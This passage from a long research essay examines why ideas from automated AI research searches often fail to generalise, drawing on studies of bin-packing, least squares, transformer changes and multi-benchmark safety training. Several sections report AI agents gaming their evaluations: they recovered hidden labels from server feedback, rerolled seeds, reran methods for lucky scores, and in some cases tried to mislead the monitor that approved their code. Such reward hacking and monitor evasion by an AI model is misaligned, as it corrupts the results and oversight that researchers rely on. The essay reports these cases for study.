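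The usual way to detect a shortcut is an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses data chosen to differ from the training data. For mathematics, the training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K and the out-of-distribution problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. For code, the test problems were harder than the training problems. High-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the datasets still passed these tests.

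The tests probably missed the shortcuts because they used new problems but the researchers turned those problems into a dataset in the same way. If several language models answer an AIME problem, the most common answer may well be right there too. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if it changes what the shortcut depends on. The counting rule would have failed on a dataset with one answer per problem, but someone would already need to suspect the rule to think of that test.

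For the same reason, the out-of-distribution part of the chat score is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the chat test data came from two other preference benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and the agents' scores included results on both from the start. The transfer to mathematics is more convincing because the task changed as well as the source of the examples.

Some agents exploited the scoring process. They used feedback from the server to recover hidden labels, or tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the task was to train a model to judge them. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched one, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only at very low limits, such as ten in hundreds of hours of search. Anthropic says it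 detected and disqualified entries that used such exploits.

A scorer exploit is easy to expose because the gain disappears when someone else computes the score on data the agent has never had access to. A dataset shortcut can pass that check and fail only on a dataset built differently.

### Packing rules on unfamiliar data

Testing an algorithm takes much less compute than training a model, so researchers can try an evolved algorithm on thousands of problems. *Online bin packing* is a popular example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each one into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. A well-known rule, Best-Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. Systems such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch use a language model to evolve rules that do better than Best-Fit.

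The original papers tested these rules on problems much like the ones used in the search. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. The largest reversal involved a rule that FunSearch had evolved on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a common model of real-world item sizes:

| Bins used beyond the theoretical minimum | Best-Fit | FunSearch's Weibull rule |
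|---|---|---|
| Weibull problems with 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Average over the 12 datasets | 5.85% | 113.21% |

The evolved rule wasted about a sixth as many bins as Best-Fit on the kind of problem it was evolved on. Across the full collection, though, it used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of bins. It came last of the ten rules on every dataset, even one where item sizes follow the same type of distribution, a Weibull, with different parameters.

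Best-Fit came first overall, but another FunSearch rule, which Sim and colleagues call FS1, came second. FS1 rates each bin mainly by how much space would be left after adding the item, and it strongly prefers a nearly exact fit. This is close to what Best-Fit does, and it makes sense for items of almost any size. The Weibull rule does not work in general, and it is hard to see why it would. It combines powers of the item's size and the bin's free space, then subtracts the neighbouring bin's score.

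The same system produced both rules and scored each one only by the number of bins it used on the training problems. This kind of scoring can therefore produce either narrow or general rules. A narrow rule can still be valuable to a company whose items always follow the same distribution, but it is a poor guide for anyone who wants to learn how to pack bins.

### A solver that is only as accurate as its target

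The scoring rule can also limit an idea without any cheating. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) evolved programs for least squares, the basic statistical task of finding the linear relationship that fits a set of data with the smallest squared error. It scored each program on speed, provided that the program's error was within a set margin of the smallest possible error.

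In one experiment, the search used an accuracy margin of 0.01% and two types of problem. One type had 20,000 rows and 1,000 columns of data and was very sensitive to small numerical errors. The other had 30,000 rows and 2,000 columns and was much less sensitive. The resulting program was faster than all the standard solvers on problems of other sizes and sensitivities. It also met looser accuracy targets, but failed when the researchers tightened the margin to 0.0001%.

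The scoring rule explains this well, because extra accuracy takes time and a program gets no credit for being more accurate than the target. In a separate experiment on particle-physics data, also with a margin of 0.01%, the evolved solver was twice as fast as the next-fastest one. Both met the target, but the evolved solver's excess error was about 25 times as large. Pirazzini and Lange found that stopping earlier accounted for only part of the speed-up.

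In other experiments, with accuracy targets as strict as one part in ten billion, the evolved programs matched or beat every standard solver. The search could therefore find accurate programs when the score required them, so the failure at 0.0001% came from the target the researchers had set. The winning nanoGPT recipe in the Stanford study, which probably made the model much larger, may be a similar case.

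### Programs that fit every visible example

A perfect score can be just as misleading. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a search system examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to write the program that produced them. One hidden program turns 12 into [2, 2, 3] and 30 into [2, 3, 5]. The right answer is a program that finds prime factors. A program that only lists the examples would also reproduce them all, but would fail on any new number.

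The system discouraged such programs by forbidding memorised answers in its instructions and penalising long programs and code that overlapped with the examples. Even so, 42 of 115 runs failed the hidden tests, and 36 of those 42 had a perfect score on the visible examples. The 73 successful runs also fit every visible example, so about a third of the perfect scores (36 of 109) came from programs that did not implement the rule.

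Those 36 runs had already reached the highest possible accuracy on their examples, so more searching on the same examples would not have helped much, and only new examples could show that anything was wrong.

### Whether complexity is a warning sign

The 36 misleading programs averaged 834 characters, against 250 for the successful ones, which suggests being more suspicious of complicated ideas. Theory also supports this, because a short recipe, like the 32-token ones that Bertran and colleagues tested, has little room to overfit.

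Dong and colleagues also tracked how the length of the best program changed during each run, as the system revealed more examples. The program passed the hidden tests in 9 of the 34 runs where it grew steadily longer, and in 17 of the 18 where it grew steadily shorter. Their explanation is that a program often grows because patches are being added for individual examples, and shrinks when a rule makes those patches unnecessary.

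Hard problems could produce the same pattern, because they need longer programs and are also easier to get wrong. The researchers therefore adjusted for each problem's estimated difficulty in a larger set of runs. Programs that grew steadily still succeeded about 23 percentage points less often than expected, and those that shrank steadily succeeded about 21 points more often.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) evolved formulas that estimate a language model's uncertainty about a factual claim, in order to flag false claims. The search scored formulas on one dataset, PopQA, and the researchers then tested the best ones on PopQA's test set and eight other datasets. The instructions allowed at most three features, meaning quantities computed from the model's outputs.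 Formulas written by the open model gpt-oss-120b stayed within this limit, but those written by Claude models used 10 to 30.

The more complicated formulas generalised better, but complexity may not be the reason, because Claude and gpt-oss-120b also differ in many other ways. Among programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and among those written by Claude Opus 4.5, longer ones tended to do better on PopQA's test set. For the other models, program length had no consistent link with performance. The best evolved formulas also beat the strongest existing method on six of the nine datasets and tied with it on one.

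These evolved formulas did not beat the best existing methods on a different task, deciding which of a model's translations, summaries and other answers to withhold as unreliable. The best transferred formula scored 54.5, compared with 54.6 for the best existing methods, and many of the other evolved formulas did worse. All the formulas used signals from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so nobody knows whether they would work on another.

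The bin-packing rules are another counterexample. FS1 generalised and is a long list of conditions with about twenty constants chosen by the search, while the Weibull rule failed badly and is only a few lines long, with five constants.

In the weak-to-strong study, the agents' ideas became more complicated at first, then stayed about as complex while their PGR kept rising. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents weren't just adding tricks. This is only weak reassurance, because they compared complexity with scores on the search dataset, not with transfer to new datasets.

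The effect of the extra code seems to matter more than its length. A special case in one of Dong and colleagues' programs may affect a single example, so it can raise the visible score without helping anywhere else. Each feature in a Claude formula affects every claim, so a feature that helped with only a few PopQA claims would be likely to harm others. There is therefore good reason to suspect an idea that grew by adding special cases, but not one that is merely long. A short idea can still depend on something the next setting lacks.

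### Human ideas have also failed to transfer

Researchers were inventing methods that worked only in their own experiments long before they automated the process. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, on general text prediction, language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference to performance.

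Many of the changes that did help were minor, such as a different activation function. Others added parameters or slowed the model down. Several of the rest were developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that gains can depend on implementation details that papers rarely mention. Coding mistakes are a less likely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

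Some changes suited one task and not another:

| | Ordinary transformer | Transparent attention | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 26.62 | 26.80 | 26.58 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 54.31 | 73.67 |
| Summarisation | 17.78 | 10.40 | 10.76 |

Transparent attention, which adds connections between layers, looked slightly better than the ordinary transformer on translation but was far worse on language understanding and summarization. The Evolved Transformer (2019) is especially relevant because it came from an automated evolutionary search. It roughly matched the ordinary transformer on translation and did somewhat better on language understanding, but was much worse on summarization.

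Narang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every change, arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't need special settings. This is a severe test, because the wrong settings can hide a real gain, as they did with Muon. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Retuning lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the 2.182 that the ordinary transformer had reached after the same number of steps.

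Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, again with fixed settings. (The paper's count of 20 includes the baseline.) After a correction for the number of tests, only two changes clearly improved the average score on 12 benchmarks, and five clearly lowered it. One of the two changes that helped then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

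The study also shows that the choice of score matters. One change replaced the softmax in the attention step, which makes a token's attention weights add up to 1, with a sigmoid, which doesn't. Validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. Another change, to the connections between layers, raised the loss by 13% but lowered accuracy by only 6 points. A search that rewarded low validation loss would have ranked the sigmoid change higher, even though it reduced accuracy more. The search would still have rejected both changes because both raised the loss. The study therefore did not find a change that improves the loss while greatly reducing accuracy, but its results make such a change more plausible.

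By these standards, Anthropic's agents did not do obviously worse than human researchers. The agents' two ideas worked in three of four trials on new datasets, while most of the published transformer changes failed in a new codebase. But four trials are very few, and Anthropic allowed retuning, which Narang and colleagues did not. The human researchers had also usually tried their methods on more than one task before publishing, whereas the agents had optimised for a single dataset.

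## Searching over several benchmarks and testing on one held back

The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study searched for ideas using one dataset, and one of their two best ideas then made results worse on another. An obvious remedy is to score every idea on several benchmarks, so that an idea that suits only one isn't selected. Researchers can also keep a benchmark out of the search and test the resulting ideas on it.

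### Two uses for an extra benchmark

Including a benchmark in the search objective changes which ideas the search finds. Agents try to raise their score on it, so that score comes to overstate how well the winning idea works, for the reasons described earlier. A held-out benchmark plays no part in the search, so it gives a fair estimate of how well the winner works on that kind of data. It can reveal ideas that don't transfer, but it doesn't help the search find better ones.

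The held-out score is a fair estimate only if researchers choose the winner before they see it. Suppose a search ends with three finalists that score 41%, 46% and 39% on the held-out benchmark. Picking the second is sensible, but doing so makes the benchmark a validation set, because it helped select the winner. If the three were equally good, the highest score would be too high by up to 0.85 standard deviations on average, as in Smith and Winkler's example. With 200 test questions and accuracy near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points. An unbiased estimate for the winner then requires another benchmark. The same problem builds up more slowly when researchers look at a held-out result, change their system and run the search again.

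### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined both uses in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

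Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each idea in this study was a training method and got about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on benchmark data, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks inside the objective. A separate evaluator tested the trained model and returned the share of the possible improvement that it had achieved on each benchmark:

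share of gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score)

A share of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative share means the model got worse. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions.

The number they tried to raise was the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. In this invented example, the untrained model scores 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60:

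| | Scores after training | Shares of gap closed | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow idea | 0.90, 0.82, 0.60 | 80%, 70%, 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Broad idea | 0.70, 0.64, 0.76 | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

The narrow idea has the better ordinary average, but it leaves the third benchmark at its baseline, so its gain there is zero, which makes the product of its gains zero. The study also gave a score of zero to any method that made a benchmark worse.

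In one of the sycophancy experiments, the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on public data. Their best method closed 41.0% of the gap on a benchmark that tests feedback to users, but only 1.5% on ELEPHANT, another sycophancy benchmark. Its geometric mean over all three benchmarks was 6.0%, yet it would have looked like a large success if the search had used only the feedback benchmark. When the agents could use any training method, their best result closed 67.7% of the gap on the feedback benchmark and 33.3% on ELEPHANT, with a geometric mean of 26.4%.

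A capability check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. It compared 95% confidence intervals before and after training, on 200 or 300 questions per test. With so few questions, it could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The check therefore ruled out a collapse in these abilities, but some of the safety gains may have come with a real loss of usefulness.

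### What happened on the hidden benchmarks

For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to test the same underlying problem with different material. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmark was an unseen part of one the agents had optimized for. The other eight hidden benchmarks differed more from those the agents had used.

| Failure | Gap closed on the climbed benchmarks | Hidden test | Size of the larger model used later |
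|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under European data-protection law | 3.7 times |
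| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for errors | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations built on a false premise | 2 times |

On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If each method had been as likely to do worse as better, this would happen about one time in a thousand, so some of the improvement clearly transferred.

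But an untrained model is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show that the whole gain carried over or that the method works better than a standard published remedy. The agents also began by surveying the literature, and most of their methods were variants of known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Such ideas had already passed some tests elsewhere, which may partly explain why they transferred.

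Chen and colleagues then chose one method per failure for two further tests, taking the method with the highest score on the hidden benchmark from the top three on each leaderboard. They point out that this choice turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set, so they relied on a separate behavioural audit as the final test.

The audit used Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it has would affect the whole audit.

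The other test applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted in every case, including four in which the larger model came from a different family. This test reused the benchmark that helped pick the method, but the larger models played no part in the choice. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the result gives little information about frontier models.

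A smaller experiment checked whether a higher score on the climbed benchmarks predicts a better audit. The researchers audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two failures, with 100 conversations per method:

| Average Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at about the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
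| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the middling method improved safety by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, it did about as well as the winner. The benchmarks separated bad methods from good ones, but the winners were little or no safer than the middling methods in the audit. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal at that point, or that small models may be close to their limit. They also note that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress stops or slows down.

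### Climbing one benchmark at a time

The most important experiment for judging this remedy removed the variety. In one prompt-injection search, the agents could see and raise their score on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The researchers then retrained the winner and tested it on three others:

| Benchmark | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (climbed) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
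| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark. The Tensor Trust results support this, but the InjecAgent result doesn't, since the method did almost as well there as on the benchmark it was optimized on. A single held-out benchmark can be as unrepresentative as a single training benchmark. InjecAgent was the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study, and anyone who had used it as the only test would have concluded that the single-benchmark method transferred well.

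A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents worked to improve their scores, each on a different benchmark, and together they produced 405 methods that passed the checks.

| Benchmark climbed | Gap closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers tested each team's winner on three unseen benchmarks. For all three winners, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner's score rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two.

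In the main study, by contrast, agents optimized for HarmBench and two sets of JailbreakBench attacks together, and their top method also improved the model on StrongREJECT. This is good evidence that a more varied objective helps ideas transfer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the teams differed in size, and it includes only three single-benchmark winners on jailbreaks and one on prompt injection.

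The most useful extra test in the jailbreak experiment was a set of harmless requests. A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing almost everything, which a fourth jailbreak benchmark would not have caught. The researchers therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One rejected method left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

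### Lucky reruns and the comparison with people

After the searches, a monitor checked 1,601 trajectories for cheating, each a record of an agent's work on one method. It flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Some did more than one of these things.

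None of the 39 became a winner, and the only one to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The count includes only cheating that the monitor could detect, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

An honest search has a milder version of the same problem, because each winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the agents with people. They asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of search on average.

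The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people could not see any results or revise their ideas. That is a serious handicap when scores are combined with a geometric mean, since a person's single attempt scores zero if it fails on one benchmark. An agent can see which benchmark hasn't improved and work on it. At least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero on only four of the seven failures. The scores also come from the benchmarks the agents optimized against, so they don't show whether the agents' methods transfer better than human ones. In a related test, 30 searches that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started without one.

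### When the audit becomes the target

For larger models, Chen and colleagues moved the Petri audit inside the objective. They wanted to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, and using three to five benchmarks for each would have meant 30 to 50 evaluations of every trained model. A plain geometric mean of ten shares would also be zero whenever a single one failed to improve, so they used a gentler formula:

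score = (number improved ÷ 10) × geometric mean of the shares closed on those that improved

A method that closes 20% of the gap on all ten behaviours scores 20%, while one that closes half the gap on a single behaviour and does nothing for the other nine scores 5%.

The best accepted method closed 21.6% of the gap by this measure on a model with 32 billion parameters, and 38.7% on one with 72 billion. Another method reached 48.0% on the smaller model, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests more often. The agents repeatedly found methods that raised the safety score this way, and only a separate check kept them from being selected. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model.

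Claude Sonnet 5 then did the same kind of search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. With about 2,400 training examples, its best solution closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests the approach can work on a production-grade model. But the search selected that solution by its audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of transfer than the audit results in the main study, which played no part in selection.

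### Research tasks with hidden datasets

People chose and checked every benchmark in the August study by hand. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks. Each task specifies a field of machine learning, the parts of a program that an agent may rewrite, and two separate groups of datasets. The agent runs its experiments on the *meta-train* datasets. DiscoGen then tests the agent's final algorithm on the *meta-test* datasets, which the agent has never seen.

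In one example, the agent designs a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. It experiments with a simulated walking robot and an arcade-style game, and the meta-test uses a robot arm and a survival game. DiscoGen creates the meta-test files only after the agent has stopped. It replaces everything except the parts the agent was supposed to write, so the agent can't raise its meta-test score by tampering with the scoring code.

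DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, which sounds more varied than it is. With *d* datasets, each one can be in meta-train, in meta-test or unused, and both groups need at least one:

number of ways to divide the datasets = 3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1

Language modelling has four datasets, which can be divided in 50 ways. Combining these divisions with the other options gives 4,200 tasks, but all of them use the same four datasets. Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of tasks across all domains.

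Goldie and colleagues also assembled a fixed set of tasks called DiscoBench and used it to test agents built on three open models from 2025. They reported Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a difference in ratings corresponds to an expected rate of winning. Converted in this way, the ratings imply that the agents' algorithms would beat the standard human-designed ones this often:

| Model | On meta-train datasets | On meta-test datasets |
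|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 30% |
| Devstral 2 | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20% | 23% |

Two of the three did somewhat worse against the standard algorithms on unseen datasets, and one did slightly better. These changes are modest and fairly uncertain, and the models are well behind the best ones available now. The ratings measure only relative performance, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy an algorithm lost.

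Averages like these can hide how well the top-scoring algorithms transfer. Goldie and colleagues describe two discovered algorithms that transferred especially well, and neither was among the best on the meta-train datasets. The top performers on those datasets generally transferred poorly. Goldie and colleagues give no figures for this, but it is what we would expect from the optimizer's curse. A search that kept only the algorithm with the top meta-train score would have discarded both. Some of the agents' programs failed for simpler reasons, such as hard-coding the data size to match the meta-train datasets.

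A second experiment varied the number of tasks used to revise an agent's instructions. A language model rewrote the instructions 30 times, based on how well the agent's algorithms had done. All 30 revisions used the same task in one version and were spread over 5, 10 or 30 tasks in the others.

| Tasks used for tuning | Rating on meta-test datasets, familiar fields | Rating on meta-test datasets, new fields |
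|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

In a direct comparison, the instructions tuned on 30 tasks should beat those tuned on one about 64% of the time in familiar fields and 56% in new ones. The ratings on meta-train datasets did not show this pattern, so a test on those alone would have missed the benefit. The single-task instructions dealt mostly with one arcade game, while the 30-task version gave broader advice. Part of the improvement may come from writing code that runs more often, because the share of successful attempts also rose. The researchers tuned only one set of instructions for each number of tasks, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

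*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports similar evidence. Its system, DiscoRL, learns the rule by which reinforcement-learning agents update themselves, and training on more varied environments produced a more general rule. The rule is a neural network rather than an idea stated in words, so nobody can reimplement it from a description. The result still supports the view that variety matters during the search as well as in the final test.

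### Sealing the final score

Another proposal concentrates on whether a result is genuine. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, published the Discovery Certification Protocol in September. Before an agent starts, the people running the audit register the task, the model, the budget and the rules for choosing a winner. The agent must commit to its final output before the evaluator reveals any score on the sealed data. The audit then has up to three parts:

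- The output must beat a baseline on the sealed data by a minimum useful amount, after allowing for uncertainty.
- New agents try to reach the same score with the original starting information and any web pages the first agent read, but without its experimental results. If any of them succeeds, the experiments weren't needed to reach that score.
- An optional comparison gives some agents truthful feedback from their experiments and others neutral messages, to measure how much the feedback helps.

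If none of 96 new agents reaches the score, we can be 99% confident that the chance of another agent reaching it is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%.

Ning and colleagues tried this on two problems with real data. The agent had to estimate how four on-or-off choices, which give 16 configurations, affect a data-analysis program. It started with two results, could measure eight more, and had to predict the remaining six. On yacht data, the agent scored 0.77. The best of the 96 new agents scored 0.46, which is not surprising because the new agents had only two of the 16 results.

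When other agents started the yacht problem from scratch with truthful feedback, only 9 of 30 came close to the original score, and 16 of 30 did on the second problem, which uses radar data. So a sealed test can confirm that an output is good even when the process that produced it often produces worse ones. The researchers ran these audits themselves, and no independent authority has issued a certificate.

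All of the protocol's tests stay within the registered task, so passing them is not evidence that an idea will transfer. FunSearch's Weibull packing rule, for example, could have passed the first test despite failing on other kinds of problem. The protocol can show that a score is real and that the agent needed its experiments to reach it, but finding out whether the idea works elsewhere requires data from outside the task.

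### What the extra benchmarks cost

The compute needed depends on whether the system has to train a new model for each benchmark. In the August study, the system trained one model per method and then tested it several times. If training takes 30 minutes and each test takes ten, going from one benchmark to four raises the time per idea from 40 minutes to 70. But an idea for training language models may need a new training run on every dataset, in which case four datasets take four times as much compute as one.

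With the same number of evaluations, a search that could test 500 ideas on one dataset could test only 125 on four. If scores are normally distributed, this loss is fairly small, because the best of 125 is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.0 for the best of 500. The loss matters more when each round of search builds on the one before. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) found that evaluation was usually the slowest part of their evolutionary search, so more accurate or thorough simulations left time for fewer rounds.

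The geometric mean can also make the objective noisier. Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, for a geometric mean of 26%. If chance raises the third share to 10%, the geometric mean rises to 33%, and if chance lowers it to zero, the geometric mean falls to zero. The ordinary average would only move between 40% and 43%. Chance can easily change a share by this much. With 200 questions and a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the random error in measured accuracy is about 3.5 points, or 7 points as a share of the gap. This kind of search therefore needs larger test sets or repeated runs, particularly for the benchmark that has improved least.

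Requiring every idea to work everywhere also throws away specialised ideas that someone could use. Aït Aoudia and colleagues evolved an equalizer, a program that undoes the distortion in a received radio signal, for one particular signal format. It outperformed the best-known methods and had 3.6 times lower latency than the strongest of them. A company that builds receivers for that format doesn't need the program to work on others, but a geometric mean over several formats could have given the program a score of zero. The benchmarks in the objective should therefore resemble the settings where people plan to use the idea. A search can also save each idea's score on each benchmark, so that an idea that fails the general test can still be used on the data where it works.

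## Retesting ideas at successively larger scales

A held-out benchmark can show that an idea works on other data, but not that it works in a larger run. To test this without using too much compute, researchers try many ideas in small runs and retest only the few that do well in larger ones.

### The procedure and its cost

Suppose a search has produced 1,000 ideas and the smallest useful experiment takes 1 GPU-hour. Staged promotion then works like this:

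1. Run all 1,000 ideas at the smallest size, along with the baseline.
2. Run the best 50 with ten times the compute, after retuning the settings that depend on size, such as the learning rate, for both the ideas and the baseline.
3. Run the best five of those with 100 times the compute, retuning again.

| Stage | Ideas | GPU-hours per idea | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
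| 2 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 500 |

The total is 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for testing every idea at the top size. At that size, 2,000 GPU-hours would be enough to test only 20 ideas.

If the team retunes by trying four learning rates for each idea in the second and third stages, the total rises to 5,000 GPU-hours. Without retuning, a good idea with the wrong settings can look like one that doesn't scale, as happened with Muon.

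### What the first stage throws away

The procedure doesn't retest ideas rejected at the first stage, so the slow starter in the earlier example of crossing loss curves would never get a larger run.

How much a team loses this way depends on how well the results at different sizes agree. The table below assumes that the ideas' gains are normally distributed at both the smallest and the top size, which makes the rank correlation almost equal to the ordinary correlation. The last column assumes that the team could test all 50 promoted ideas at the top size.

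| Correlation between sizes | Pairs of ideas in the same order at both sizes | Chance that the best idea at the top size is promoted | Gain of the best promoted idea, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 99% | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 80% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 24% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 2.2 |

*Signal and Noise* (2025) uses decision accuracy, the measure in the second column, to judge how well results from small models predict which dataset will suit a large model.

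The best of all 1,000 ideas would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the team misses the best idea about half the time but loses little, because one of the 50 is usually nearly as good. This assumes that the ideas' values are normally distributed. If a few ideas are worth far more at large scale than all the others, missing one of them would be a large loss.

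A team can't measure the correlation between small-run and larger-run scores from the promoted ideas alone. If the correlation is 0.7 across all 1,000 ideas, it will be only about 0.34 among the top 50, because their small-run scores are so similar. Promoting some low-ranked or random ideas as well would give a better estimate.

Testing ten randomly chosen rejects at the second stage would take 100 GPU-hours, but would reliably detect wrongly rejected ideas only if they were common. If none of the ten beat the baseline, up to a quarter of all the rejected ideas could still do so (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% would require testing about 60 rejects, which would take 600 GPU-hours, more than the whole second stage.

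### Scoring an idea by its trend

A team can run each idea at several sizes and extrapolate, instead of ranking ideas at one size. The team would then keep the slow starter, because a line fitted to its shrinking deficit over the first three sizes would predict that it soon overtakes the baseline.

Real measurements are noisy, and extrapolation magnifies the noise. Suppose a team measures an idea's gain at three sizes, each ten times the last, and fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If each measurement has noise with standard deviation σ, and the target is *d* powers of ten above the middle size, then:

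uncertainty of the predicted gain = σ × √(1/3 + *d*²/2)

Running each idea for 0.01, 0.1 and 1 GPU-hour would take only 1.11 GPU-hours. For a 100 GPU-hour target, *d* is 3 and the uncertainty is 2.2σ. If σ is 0.12% of the loss, roughly the noise estimated earlier for a single speedrun, the luckiest of 1,000 worthless ideas would seem to lower the loss by about 0.9%, as much as nearly a fifth more compute would. For a target 25 million times larger than the biggest test run, the uncertainty rises to about 6σ.

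Repeating the runs reduces this noise, but a straight line may be the wrong fit. Very small models may behave differently from larger ones, and losses flatten as they approach their lowest achievable value. Settings that suit one size better than another also distort the slope.

Extrapolating trends from several model sizes has not yet worked better than simple rankings for choosing training data. *DataDecide* (2025) compared eight ways of fitting scaling laws with ranking datasets at one small size, and none was more efficient. A ranking at one size can't predict whether the curves for two datasets will cross at a larger size, but it worked well enough to suggest that they seldom do. That may not hold for architectures, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew steadily with compute.

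### The staged selection behind Lion

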